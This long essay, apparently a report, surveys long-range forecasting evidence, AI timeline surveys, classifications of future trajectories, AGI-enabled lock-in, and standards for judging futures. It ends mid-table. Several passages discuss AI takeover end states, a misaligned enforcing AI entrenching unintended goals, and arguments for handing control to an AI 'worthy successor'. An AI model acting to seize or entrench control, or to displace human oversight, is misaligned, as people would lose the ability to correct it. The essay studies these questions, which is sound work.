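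Accuracy fell as forecasts reached further ahead, about two and a half times faster for borders than for nuclear status. At 25 years, the forecasters still did better than a rule of predicting no change, and better than a rule that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72 per cent to changes that happened and 9 per cent to changes that did not, compared with 52 and 13 per cent for the other forecasters. Specialists in borders had no such advantage. Tetlock and colleagues think this may be because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas political science has few firm principles about when borders move.

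The researchers acknowledge the study's faults. The samples were small and the test of expertise was crude. The forecasters had only about a minute for each country. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who put a risk at 3 per cent had to choose between 0 and 10. Zero made up 65 per cent of answers. The 25-year questions were an afterthought in a larger project. The researchers also accept that they asked fairly easy questions about a fairly calm period.

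The small number of events is at least as serious a problem. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and the first two held their tests in the same year. The study counted the same tests at several horizons and for both groups of forecasters, so these three countries account for all ten positive outcomes in the nuclear data. Anyone who was worried about South Asia and North Korea in 1997 would have scored well. Identifying those risks took knowledge, but three countries are a narrow basis for claims about long-range forecasting in general.

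Tetlock and colleagues describe a dispute over long-range forecasting. Radical sceptics believe that events too small to notice can change the course of history, and that anyone who forecasts well over decades is merely lucky. Moderate meliorists agree that much long-range forecasting fails, but they expect it to work in some areas, where stable forces pull a system back after a shock. Each camp can explain away almost any result. Sceptics can call the nuclear questions easy, and meliorists can say that the study of borders is still immature. The researchers therefore want both sides to bet, before the next study, on how large the experts' advantage will be, and to state how far each possible result would change their minds.

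The evidence so far slightly favours the meliorists, because the sceptics make the broader claim and a single good exception counts against it. It also suggests that a map can assign probabilities to drivers such as the number of countries able to make the most advanced chips, which changes slowly and depends on large factories that outsiders can observe, much as a weapons programme does. A probability is harder to justify for whether two rival AI powers will fight over territory, which is closer to the questions on which specialists had no advantage.

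Tetlock and colleagues also projected their results to 50 and 100 years by fitting a curve to the scores. On this projection, the nuclear specialists would still comfortably beat a constant answer of 50 per cent after a century, while forecasts about borders would become no better than that answer just after 50 years. The curve was fitted to scores at only three horizons. A constant 50 per cent is also a weak benchmark when events are rare, since always predicting no change would beat it too.

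### How yearly risks add up

Some claims about the distant future require only an estimate of yearly risk and some arithmetic. If an event has probability *f* in any one year, the chance of avoiding it that year is 1 − *f*. The chance of avoiding it for *T* years in a row is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *T* times, provided the risk stays constant and the years are independent. The probability that it happens at least once is therefore:

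P = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ

| Yearly risk | 20 years | 50 years | 100 years | 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 6% | 14% | 26% | 45% |
| 1% | 18% | 39% | 63% | 87% |
| 3% | 46% | 78% | 95% | 99.8% |

Few people could say with confidence whether the yearly risk of a nuclear war is 0.3, 1 or 3 per cent. Over two centuries, a yearly risk of 0.3 per cent makes a war slightly less likely than not, and 3 per cent makes it almost certain. Even at the lowest rate, the risk is large enough that a 200-year map has to include it.

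In 1997 Tetlock's forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The specialists' average answers were 5 per cent for the next 10 years, 11 for 25, 29 for 50 and 40 for 100. These answers fit the formula well, since each corresponds to a constant yearly risk of about 0.5 to 0.7 per cent. The other forecasters answered 13, 18, 30 and 42 per cent for the same periods, which implies about 1.4 per cent a year over the first decade but only 0.5 per cent over the century. They may have expected the danger to fade, or they may have made the common mistake of settling on a first estimate and raising it too little for longer periods.

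The specialists scored better up to 2022 because they had given lower probabilities of nuclear war, and none happened. If one had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse than the others. At 50 and 100 years the two groups gave almost the same answer, so their track records don't help in choosing between them.

The formula fails when the yearly risk changes. The chance of avoiding the event is then the product of each year's chance of avoiding it. Suppose a new technology carries a risk of 3 per cent a year for 20 years, until people learn to control it, and 0.1 per cent a year afterwards. The total risk over 200 years is about 55 per cent. Applying the early rate to the whole period would give 99.8 per cent, and applying the later rate would give 18 per cent. Risks from advanced AI may well follow a pattern like this, with most of the danger in a short transition. A lock-in could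 also change the yearly risk, and might even make the later centuries easier to predict than the next few decades.

When the rate is uncertain, map-makers should also work out the total for each rate they consider possible and average those totals, rather than put a single best guess into the formula. If someone thinks 0.3 and 3 per cent a year are equally likely, the formula gives totals of 45 and 99.8 per cent over 200 years, which average about 72 per cent. Using the average rate of 1.65 per cent instead gives 96 per cent, which is too high.

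### The existential-risk tournament

People disagree far more about the yearly risk from AI than the table above allows for. In 2022 Tetlock and others ran a tournament in which 169 specialists and superforecasters estimated threats to humanity, some as far ahead as 2100. Superforecasters are people who did outstandingly well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about geopolitics over short periods. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. The participants had four months and a reward for sharing their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much.

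The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI. The concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. If the risk is spread evenly over the rest of the century, these estimates amount to about 0.3 per cent a year and less than 0.002 per cent a year.

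Some of the probabilities people give for rare catastrophes may hardly reflect their beliefs. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), describes an earlier survey by the institute on human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5 per cent when the question asked for a percentage, but about one in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when it asked for odds of one in some number and gave examples of other rare events. Anyone who collects such probabilities to map possible futures should ask in both forms and publish both answers.

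The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports scores for 38 short-range questions, out of the tournament's 172, whose answers are now known. Participants underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and specialists 8.6 per cent. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent and specialists 24.6 per cent.

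They made the opposite mistake on climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, when even the superforecasters had expected 320,000. Map-makers therefore can't correct forecasts just by assuming that all technology arrives sooner than people think.

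Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate and perhaps did a little better than predicting no change, but it did not beat the rule that continued the trend. This counts less against the participants than it may seem to, because many of the questions concerned slow variables or unlikely events over about three years, and simple rules do well in those conditions.

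The most important result for a long-range map is that optimists and pessimists about risks by 2100 were about equally accurate on these questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found much the same in another survey, in which people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well on one-year questions as people who expected it later. A difference could still appear when the tournament's next large group of questions comes due in 2030. Until then, people's recent forecasting records can't settle disputes about 2100.

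### When will human-level AI arrive?

The arrival of AI that can do whatever people can is probably the most influential date on a map of intelligence. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), an online copy of a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom conducted in 2012 and 2013, reports a median estimate of 2040 for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The mean was 2081 because respondents could choose any year up to 5000, and a few chose very distant ones.

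A later series of surveys asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would outperform people at every task. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) gives the combined answer as 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in the 2022 survey. The 2023 survey brought the date forward to 2047. In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues call this a shift of 13 years, which implies a 2022 date of 2060 rather than the preliminary 2059. The median date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

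Respondents' forecasts put machines outperforming people at every task in 2047, but being able to do every job only in 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date partly to economic deployment, which takes longer than building a capable system. But jobs consist of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should also be able to do every job. Much of the gap probably comes from the wording of the questions. Sarma and colleagues add that different framings of a single definition can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. The forecasts also depend on the analysts' methods, because each respondent gives only a few points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts have to make several judgements when they fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves.

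A newer panel gives a similar date to the 2023 survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of a date before 2039 and a 25 per cent chance of one after 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

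If the probability rises evenly between 2039 and 2050, these figures imply roughly a one-in-three chance of AGI by 2046, the start of a map that begins 20 years from now. Other groups' forecasts are much earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a survey open to anyone, in which the median forecast for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that the median forecast for general AI on the public forecasting site Metaculus moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025. A map based on any one group's forecasts would omit futures that another group considers likely.

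Recent events suggest that many of the later dates are too late. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) had come closer, giving a median 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or help solve, such a problem by 2040. Todd had put the chance by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

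Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on total employment or economic output by now. Map-makers should therefore treat the date of a capability and the date of its social effects as separate drivers. They should also be wary of assuming that expected dates only move closer. The survey medians went from 2040 to about 2060 and then to 2047, though the surveys used different samples and definitions. Published forecasts may also influence the companies and governments whose behaviour they predict, which makes their accuracy harder to judge.

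### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now roughly match professional forecasters on questions that close within months, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). This is little evidence about how well they can forecast 2076. Developers can learn from thousands of answers to short-range questions, and most of the institutions and habits that governed last year's events still apply. Over 25 years, Tetlock and colleagues had only three new nuclear powers to learn from. An AI system that has mastered short-range questions may have learned mainly how little changes in a few months, which could mislead it about a half-century that contains superintelligence. The tournament found no link between people's short-range accuracy and their long-range views, and there is no obvious reason to expect one in AI systems.

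Bots could still make long-range forecasting more systematic. They can answer the same question in dozens of wordings, check that the probability of an event happening within 50 years is never lower than the probability of it happening within 20, and easily repeat the exercise every month. This would expose the kind of contradictions found in human surveys, but consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

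### What a map can use at each distance

For the next 20 years, map-makers can reasonably attach probabilities to variables that change slowly. They should compare the median forecast of a large, varied group with a simple extrapolation of the trend, since the tournament's participants did not beat such extrapolations. Kahn and Wiener had already argued that large aggregate trends are easier to project than sequences of unique events. For AI, the map should show a range of dates wide enough to include both 2030 and "not this century".

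The evidence is much weaker at 50 years. Kahn and Wiener's list is the closest example of a scored 50-year forecast, and it looked only 33 years ahead. Specialists and other forecasters gave almost the same 50-year estimates of nuclear war. Forecasts for the 2070s can perhaps distinguish a 5 per cent risk from a 50 per cent one, but basing a policy on the difference between 20 and 30 per cent would be unwise.

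No detailed scenario for 200 years ahead can have more than a tiny probability, and each added detail lowers it further. Kahn and Wiener saw this problem even at 33 years. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, they explain that a projection without surprises may be more likely than any of 999 alternatives and still have much less than a one-in-a-hundred chance of coming true. Map-makers can still give a probability for a broad outcome, such as a nuclear war before 2226, provided they publish the yearly rates behind it so that others can substitute their own.

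## Mapping beyond the range of forecasts: classes of trajectory, end states and branch points

A story about 2150 that depends on ten events, each with a 70 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones did, has a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. A map that covers two centuries therefore has to contain less detail the further ahead it goes.

A map of the future can contain dated events for the first few years, such as the United States and China signing an AI treaty by 2031. For the decades after that, it can contain conditional branches, such as "if the treaty holds, governments that want an advantage turn to brain enhancement". For a century or more ahead, it can contain only broad classes of future, such as "a single power controls all advanced AI", and lasting conditions that hold whatever people decide, such as plutonium-239's half-life of about 24,000 years.

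Broad classes also keep the map readable. One yes-or-no branch point per decade would produce 2²⁰ paths after 200 years, more than a million. Map-makers have to merge many of these paths, so they need a short list of classes for the paths to end in.

### Classes of society and shapes of trajectory

Dator (2009), in *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*, explains how he built such a list from what people already believed. He gathered images of the future from government and company plans, political speeches, science fiction, opinion polls and his own students, and found that almost all of them fitted into four groups:

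- Continued growth: the economy keeps expanding, as nearly every modern government officially expects.
- Collapse: society falls to a lower level of development or dies out.
- Discipline: people give up on endless growth and organise life around survival, fair shares or a shared set of values.
- Transformation: technology, especially AI and genetic engineering, turns humanity into something "posthuman".

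Dator uses the groups in exercises that look 20 to 50 years ahead. In August 2006 his colleagues turned four large rooms at a convention centre into four versions of Hawaii in 2050, and more than 500 residents visited two of them for 45 minutes each. Dator tells participants that no group is a best or worst case and that all four are equally likely in the long run.

He gives no argument for equal likelihood, and the claim depends on where he draws the boundaries between futures. In an exercise on space travel, he splits growth into two futures, making five in total. If all five were equally likely, growth would have a probability of 40 per cent instead of 25.

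These groups pose another problem for a map of intelligence, because most of its subject falls under transformation. Ackerman (2025), in *The Workflow as Medium*, partly avoids this by asking what kind of society a given AI would produce. In Ackerman's account, an AI that runs a city efficiently and overrules its residents leads to discipline, a loss of trust in opaque systems leads to collapse, and AI agents that share in government lead to transformation.

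The Great Transition Initiative's *Which Future Are We Living In?* has three similar classes (Conventional Worlds, Barbarization and Great Transitions), which it divides into six scenarios for later this century. The class names already include a judgment about which futures are good.

In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) look millions of years ahead and sort futures by how the size of civilisation changes over time, which they plot as curves on a graph. Status quo trajectories stay roughly level, catastrophe trajectories fall, and trajectories of technological transformation or expansion into space can rise steeply. They leave the vertical axis unlabelled because a civilisation can be measured in several ways and the choice depends partly on ethics.

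They doubt that the status quo can last into the distant future, given how much farming and industry changed the world and how fast technology is changing it now. They also concede that it is debatable whether today's civilisation continues the one of 100 years ago, or even of 20 or 30. A 200-year map still needs the status quo as a class, but its makers should say which features must stay the same.

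Their discussion of catastrophe shows what lasting conditions can contribute without a forecast about politics. Survivors of a global disaster would find it easier to farm if they acted early, while people remembered how and productive crop varieties had not yet died out. But damaged soils would take time to recover, and earlier generations have used up much of the accessible phosphorus for fertiliser. Climate matters too. People with minds much like ours have lived through about three warm periods between ice ages, but farming arose only in the latest, which has been unusually stable.

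The classification is weaker at distinguishing who benefits. Baum and colleagues define human civilisation as any civilisation that traces back to people alive now, including one led by machines that people built. An AI that replaced humanity and settled the galaxy could therefore count as a successful expansion, even though they also list runaway AI among the causes of human extinction.

### Catalogues of AI end states

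Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* focuses on who would be in charge. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises its 12 outcomes. In "Benevolent Dictator", an AI runs society by strict rules and most people approve. In "Enslaved God", people confine a superintelligence and use it to produce wealth and technology, which can do good or harm. In "Gatekeeper", an AI interferes only as much as needed to stop anyone from building another superintelligence. Three outcomes have no superintelligence, because a surveillance state bans research towards it, society gives up modern technology, or humanity destroys itself first.

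The forum post *Ranking the endgames of AI development* uses a tree of yes-or-no questions to reach 12 end states, over a horizon of 100 to 200 years or more. Most of the questions have definitions that make them easier to answer consistently. A catastrophe counts as major if humanity has not regained its present technological level 100 years from now. AI is centralised if ten companies or fewer have nearly sole influence over its use. "Kill everyone" means a population decline of more than 99.9 per cent in the century after an AI takeover.

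The tree has no branch for enhanced or uploaded humans, and it puts every future in which people avoid catastrophe and never build superintelligence under a single heading. Another forum post, *60+ Possible Futures*, lists ten ways in which people might prevent AGI, including an enforced limit on computing power, a world government that records every keystroke, and a moral advance after which nobody wants to build it. Most of these would share one end state in the tree, although life under a limit on computing power would have little in common with life under total surveillance.

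| Classification | Horizon | What it sorts by | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dator | 20–50 years | Kind of society | Differences between AI futures |
| Baum and colleagues | Up to billions of years | Rise or fall of civilisation | Who holds power |
| Tegmark, in Conn | Not stated | Who is in charge, and how people live | Routes and durations |
| *Ranking the endgames of AI development* | 100–200 years or more | Catastrophe, superintelligence, control, welfare | Enhanced humans, varieties of restraint |

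The two AI catalogues treat their outcomes as final. The endgames post calls this a large assumption, because empires have risen and fallen for millennia, but gives two main reasons for it: science may run out of major discoveries, and a superintelligence in charge would probably have stable values. A commenter objected that a misaligned AI that never takes over is barely stable, and that a catastrophe is an event people might recover from. The reply was that the states need only dominate the next few centuries or so. That is long enough for a 200-year map, but the map should still give each state an expected duration.

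No single classification is enough, so a map could label each path both by whether civilisation grows, shrinks or stays level and by who controls the most capable minds. This would separate "growing, one government in control" from "growing, many groups in control", which Baum and colleagues do not separate.

### What earlier long-range exercises produced

Three earlier projects looked 85 years ahead or more, and each managed it by restricting what it tried to describe.

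Kahn wrote *The Next 200 Years* (1976) with William Brown and Leon Martel for the bicentenary of the United States. The book mainly covered population, energy, raw materials, food and the environment. It projected a world population of 15 billion in 2176, give or take a factor of two, and an average yearly income of $20,000 in 1970s dollars, give or take a factor of three. Kahn's team expected growth to slow gradually as people became rich, and saw the four centuries after 1776 as a single transition from poverty to wealth.

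Forecasts this far ahead are probably best given as wide ranges around a few totals. The United Nations now projects that world population will peak at a little over 10 billion this century, which is within the book's range of 7.5 to 30 billion. This supports the book's forecast only mildly at best, because the range is wide and 150 years remain. The book describes only one future, a favourable one, so it has no branch points and gives little help to anyone trying to prevent a bad outcome.

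In the 2010s, climate researchers wrote five "shared socioeconomic pathways", accounts of how population, education, technology and economies could develop up to 2100. They classified the pathways by how hard it would be for society to cut emissions and to adapt to a warmer climate. Both are easy in "Sustainability" and hard in "Regional Rivalry", with "Middle of the Road" in between. Adaptation is the harder task in "Inequality", while cutting emissions is harder in "Fossil-fuelled Development". World population in 2100 ranges from about 7 billion in "Sustainability" to more than 12 billion in "Regional Rivalry".

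The researchers deliberately left new climate policy out of the five stories. Modellers add it afterwards to see what each society would have to do to meet a given limit on warming. None of their models produced a scenario that kept warming to roughly 2°C in "Regional Rivalry". People mapping the futures of intelligence could copy this design by describing several societies without any AI treaty and then testing the same treaty in each. They would need a wider set of societies, because the world economy grows in all five stories, and none of them includes a global collapse or has machines take over most human work.

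The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, where the US government buries waste from nuclear weapons production, has the longest horizon, because federal rules require it to consider the next 10,000 years. Around 1990, Sandia National Laboratories asked 16 experts, in four teams, how future people might accidentally dig into the site. The teams described different societies and judged how likely each was to drill or mine there. A second panel of 13 experts then designed warnings for readers who might know no present-day language. Its ideas included fields of giant stone spikes, menacing earthworks, and messages that start with the fact that people made the place and then explain what is buried there.

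The panels could reason this far ahead because their question was narrow. Whether someone will drill through a particular layer of salt depends little on that person's government or religion. The Environmental Protection Agency narrowed the question further in its 1996 rules, which required the plant's operators to assume that society would stay as it was and that only geology, water and climate would change. This avoided arguments about future societies, but a map of intelligence can't make the same assumption, because social and technical change is its subject. It can still use narrow questions. "Will anyone in 2200 be able to switch off the systems that enforce the rules of the 2040s?" is easier to reason about than "What will government be like in 2200?"

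### The argument that near choices can last

That question matters because some people expect a few decisions this century to shape everything after them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make this case in *AGI and Lock-in*, and the philosopher William MacAskill extends it in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). *AGI and Lock-in* defines a feature of the world as locked in at some date if its long-run outcome was uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. A locked-in feature can still change. For example, if the United States or China came to dominate the world, the dominant country's system of government might keep changing, but the long-run future could still depend heavily on which country it was.

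In MacAskill's account, rulers have failed to control the distant future because they die, their successors want other things, rivals defeat them, and inventions or disasters upset their plans. He argues that advanced AI could remove each of these obstacles. A dominant power that wanted to preserve a constitution could train an AI to understand and enforce it, give that AI authority over armies and police, and store copies in many places. The power could later reload the original to check whether newer systems had drifted from their goals. Rulers might also live indefinitely, or design the next generation to agree with them.

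A government would not need all this at the start. It might entrench itself for ten years, use them to secure another 20, and use those to secure 40, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". If it had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each stage, it would have a 66 per cent chance of getting through the first four, which last 150 years in total, compared with 21 per cent if it had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each decade. It could last for ever only if the risk per stage also kept falling. If that risk started at 10 per cent and halved at each stage, the chance of never losing power would be about 81 per cent.

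MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future will be, mostly through routes other than extinction or AI disempowering humanity. He does not derive the figure, so it is best read as a sign of how seriously he takes the idea.

### Why it might not hold

People have often announced permanent arrangements that did not last. In 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed to divide the lands beyond Europe between them for ever, but within 150 years the English, French and Dutch had colonies in territory the treaty had given away. MacAskill describes a similar case, in which whoever first claims distant star systems keeps them because they are easy to defend. Some of his historical examples also weaken his argument. He cites Mary I, who burned Protestants to restore Catholicism in England, and Elizabeth I, who outlawed the Catholic Mass a few years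 later. They show that rulers often try to make a society's values permanent, but also that the attempt can fail within a decade.

MacAskill replies that constant change in the past does not imply constant change in the future. A roulette ball, for example, moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. This is a fair answer to the claim that history rules out lock-in, but it gives no date for lock-in, which is needed for a map that ends in 200 years.

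New technology is the more serious difficulty for lock-in. Castles and trenches once favoured defenders, until attackers found ways round them. MacAskill answers that a civilisation will eventually discover nearly everything it can, and that no invention will upset the order after that. Until then, AI would produce inventions faster than ever, and each might threaten an order that a government thought was secure. Lock-in within the map's range therefore depends on how long the remaining discoveries take. MacAskill expects AI to compress them into years or decades, but they might continue for centuries.

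Would-be rulers also have to align the AI that enforces their constitution. If they fail, the AI could still entrench unintended goals instead. The possibility of failure therefore casts more doubt on predictions of what would last than on the claim that something would last.

### Branches that come from people's reactions

Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection to smooth long-range stories in *Why do we need social singularity?* He argues that accounts of "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over work, culture and government, include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. In these accounts, people see their influence declining but hardly resist.

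He names several social mechanisms that could redirect events. People act on what they believe about AI, whether or not they are right, much as a rumour can ruin a sound bank. Those who earn their living from the AI industry may form a bloc to defend it, and those who lose work or freedom may form another to oppose it. Countries with different institutions will adopt AI at different speeds. Small early choices can also last. In 1846 Parliament chose between the track widths used by rival British railway companies, and most British trains still use the width it chose.

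His main idea is the "social singularity", the point at which the expectation of superintelligence changes society enough to redirect AI. This could happen before superintelligence is built, and predictions of superintelligence could even help prevent it. He cites three early signs of resistance: hunger strikes, attempts to spoil training data, and the rules on AI that American screenwriters won through a strike.

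The argument makes a single smooth path look unlikely, but it doesn't establish how much the branches matter in the long run. One of Jedlička's main precedents is the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Mechanisation continued despite them, and he accepts that such revolts often had little lasting direct effect. A map should therefore show public resistance as a branch in the middle decades and treat its effect on the class in which a path ends as a separate question. Jedlička says that he hasn't turned his mechanisms into a procedure for building scenarios and that the timing of upheavals is very hard to foresee.

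### A three-level example

Suppose a map has one near branch point. By 2032, the leading AI powers either sign a 15-year treaty, with inspections, that stops AI from carrying out AI research, or they keep racing. The 15-year limit follows Forethought's advice to make such commitments explicitly temporary. The table gives two consequences of each choice and the class of trajectory that follows if nothing later reverses that choice.

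| Choice by 2032 | What happens by the 2060s | Class in 2150 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Governments renew it and allow brain enhancement under shared rules | Slow transformation, many powers |
| Treaty | It lapses in 2047 and the race resumes | Same as one of the two rows below |
| Race | One country's lead in AI becomes decisive | Rapid transformation, one dominant power |
| Race | Public backlash brings different limits in different regions | Mixed world, no dominant power |

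The second row merges with the rows below it, leaving three classes. The map has dates only up to 2047, and it has no named leaders, laws or machines for 2150.

Some invented probabilities show how the argument over lock-in affects the choice in 2032. Suppose the treaty has a 50 per cent chance of lapsing, and any race has a 60 per cent chance of producing a dominant power. The chance of a dominant power is then 60 per cent without the treaty and 30 per cent with it. Let *q* be the chance that such a power, once established, still dominates in 2150. Ignoring dominant powers that arise later by another route, the treaty lowers the chance of a dominant power in 2150 by 0.3 × *q*.

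If MacAskill is right and *q* is 0.9, the treaty cuts that chance from 54 per cent to 27. If dominant powers fall as they have in the past and *q* is 0.1, it cuts the chance from 6 per cent to 3. At the lower value, the treaty might still be worth signing for its effects in the 2040s, but someone who wanted to influence 2150 would have much less reason to care about it. Map-makers who disagree about lock-in can share the same branches and classes if each publishes a value for *q*.

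## Sorting futures into preferable and non-preferable

The treaty in the last example makes it less likely that one power will dominate the world in 2150. That counts in its favour only if such a world is worth avoiding, and some people disagree because a single strong power might keep the peace. Mapmakers have to decide which futures are good or bad, and why, before anyone can use their map as a guide.

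In his Emerj essay, Faggella suggests marking the scenarios that "most (or many) humans" would consider morally preferable or non-preferable. He doesn't say how to count opinions, or whether people should judge the world at one date or the whole path to it. He also doesn't say whether they should rank futures or just divide them into acceptable and unacceptable.

### What a sorting rule has to settle

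Sorting futures by what "most" people want can give different results from sorting them by what "many" people want. Suppose 55 per cent of people want a future with widespread brain enhancement and 45 per cent dread it. That future is preferable by majority vote, but it belongs on both lists if it is enough that many people want or dread it. Neither method counts people who will be alive in 2150, animals, or AI systems that might be able to suffer, so someone has to decide whether and how to represent them.

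Suppose two routes lead to the same peaceful and prosperous 2150, one through decades of negotiation and the other through a war that kills a billion people. Anyone who judges only the world of 2150 has to rate the routes equally, which few people would accept. Judging whole trajectories avoids this problem, but raters then have to weigh losses in the 2050s against gains a century later.

The simplest rule is a threshold. Map-makers might call a future acceptable if nobody goes hungry and no single group rules the world. They would need to agree only on minimum standards, but the rule would give them no reason to prefer an excellent future to a barely acceptable one. If one policy gave a 90 per cent chance of a barely acceptable future and another gave an 80 per cent chance of an excellent one, the threshold would favour the safer policy. Someone who ranks futures by how good they are might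 well choose the other.

### Five standards for a good future

Many people assume that humans should stay in charge and AI should remain a tool. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) gives perhaps the best argument for this view, which is that value is always value to someone, and people are valuable to themselves whether or not something cleverer exists. A more practical argument is that people who give up control may no longer be able to correct their mistakes.

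The standard that humans stay in charge is difficult to apply because "human" has never been a fixed category. According to the Vox article, even the change to a farming diet reshaped our jaws. After two centuries of enhancement, it may be unclear who has to stay in charge to meet the standard. Permanent human control could also be wrong if AI systems have interests of their own. Conitzer imagines humans who never develop science because their goals are aligned with those of ants. Some readers may conclude that keeping a superior mind subservient wastes its potential, though Conitzer takes no position on that.

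Faggella thinks humanity should hand over to a "worthy successor". TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes him defining this as an entity that is more capable, more intelligent and better able to survive than all of humanity, and therefore more morally valuable. He argues that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humans may not be the best beings to spread it. Anyone who is glad that evolution continued past bacteria needs a reason for wanting it to stop at humans. If AI could experience kinds of happiness and value that people can't imagine, holding it back to protect one species might sacrifice an enormous good.

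But moral value does not follow from capability. A machine could be more intelligent and harder to destroy than all of humanity and still feel nothing. Handing over to such a machine would end the consciousness that Faggella wants to spread. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* sets stricter conditions for accepting AI successors, including consciousness, clearly distinct individuals, and an interest in art, science and philosophy. Nobody has a reliable test for machine consciousness, though, and a mistake might be impossible to correct. A commenter on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* similarly warns that the AI people want is not the one they will get.

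The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a position between these two. In *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, an interview with Faggella for The Trajectory, he describes the successor as a civilisation that has become wiser, with AI tools helping people think clearly and do better philosophy. This view is attractive because nobody has to settle now what the wiser civilisation should value, but people would have to recognise good moral reasoning when an AI produced it. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith accepts that AIs will face philosophical questions that humans cannot answer for them.

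In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimates a roughly 60 per cent chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. He describes Carl Shulman's proposal to train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways, see which does best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and then trust that system on moral questions. This could fail if moral knowledge depends on starting with the right intuitions, because a good forecasting record would not show whether a system had them.

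Others judge futures by the welfare of every being that can feel. Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher known for his work on animal rights, discussed the long-term future with Faggella in The Trajectory's *Optimizing the Future for Joy, and the Exploration of the Good*. The central argument is that pain is bad for whoever feels it, whatever their species and whatever they are made of. This could matter even more in future, because digital minds may come to outnumber people. If we ignored them, we could classify a world in which most minds are miserable as preferable.

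The main objection is MacAskill's worry, in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), that standard theories recommend maximising welfare by finding the single most blissful kind of life and copying it across galaxies. He proposes that similar experiences should add less and less value as they multiply, so that a varied future ranks higher. *The Reified Referent* rejects this, arguing that a change cannot improve the world if no individual gains from it. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* raises a difficulty that MacAskill acknowledges. If repeated suffering also counts for less and less, a billion tortured lives could be about as bad as a trillion, but otherwise tiny chances of immense suffering dominate every decision.

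Cosmos Institute prefers to let people find out for themselves what makes a good life, following John Stuart Mill's defence of "experiments in living". On this pluralist view, a good future is one in which different groups can live by their own values. According to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a forum post that compares several such ideals, a central commitment is that nobody, however wise, may impose their values on others. The main safeguard is a right to leave. Pluralism requires less agreement than the other standards, because people with incompatible religions or politics can accept the same rules for living apart.

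But somebody has to enforce those rules, and nobody can have the right to leave the enforcer's jurisdiction. In a world with superintelligent AI, an enforcer strong enough to guarantee everyone's exit might look much like the dominant power that pluralists fear. It would also have to decide when to intervene inside a community, for example in how parents educate their children. Reasonable people already disagree about when such intervention is justified.

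### Do people agree more on what to avoid?

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* suggests that people agree more easily on what would be a disaster than on what would be a good life. A commenter on *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* makes a similar claim and calls it empirical. Neither offers data. If they are right, people mapping futures should start with the ones to avoid.

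The table judges Faggella's five example futures under three of the standards, as a small test. The entries are illustrative, not survey results, and other people could fill them in differently.

| Future | Humans in charge | Welfare of all sentient beings | Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|
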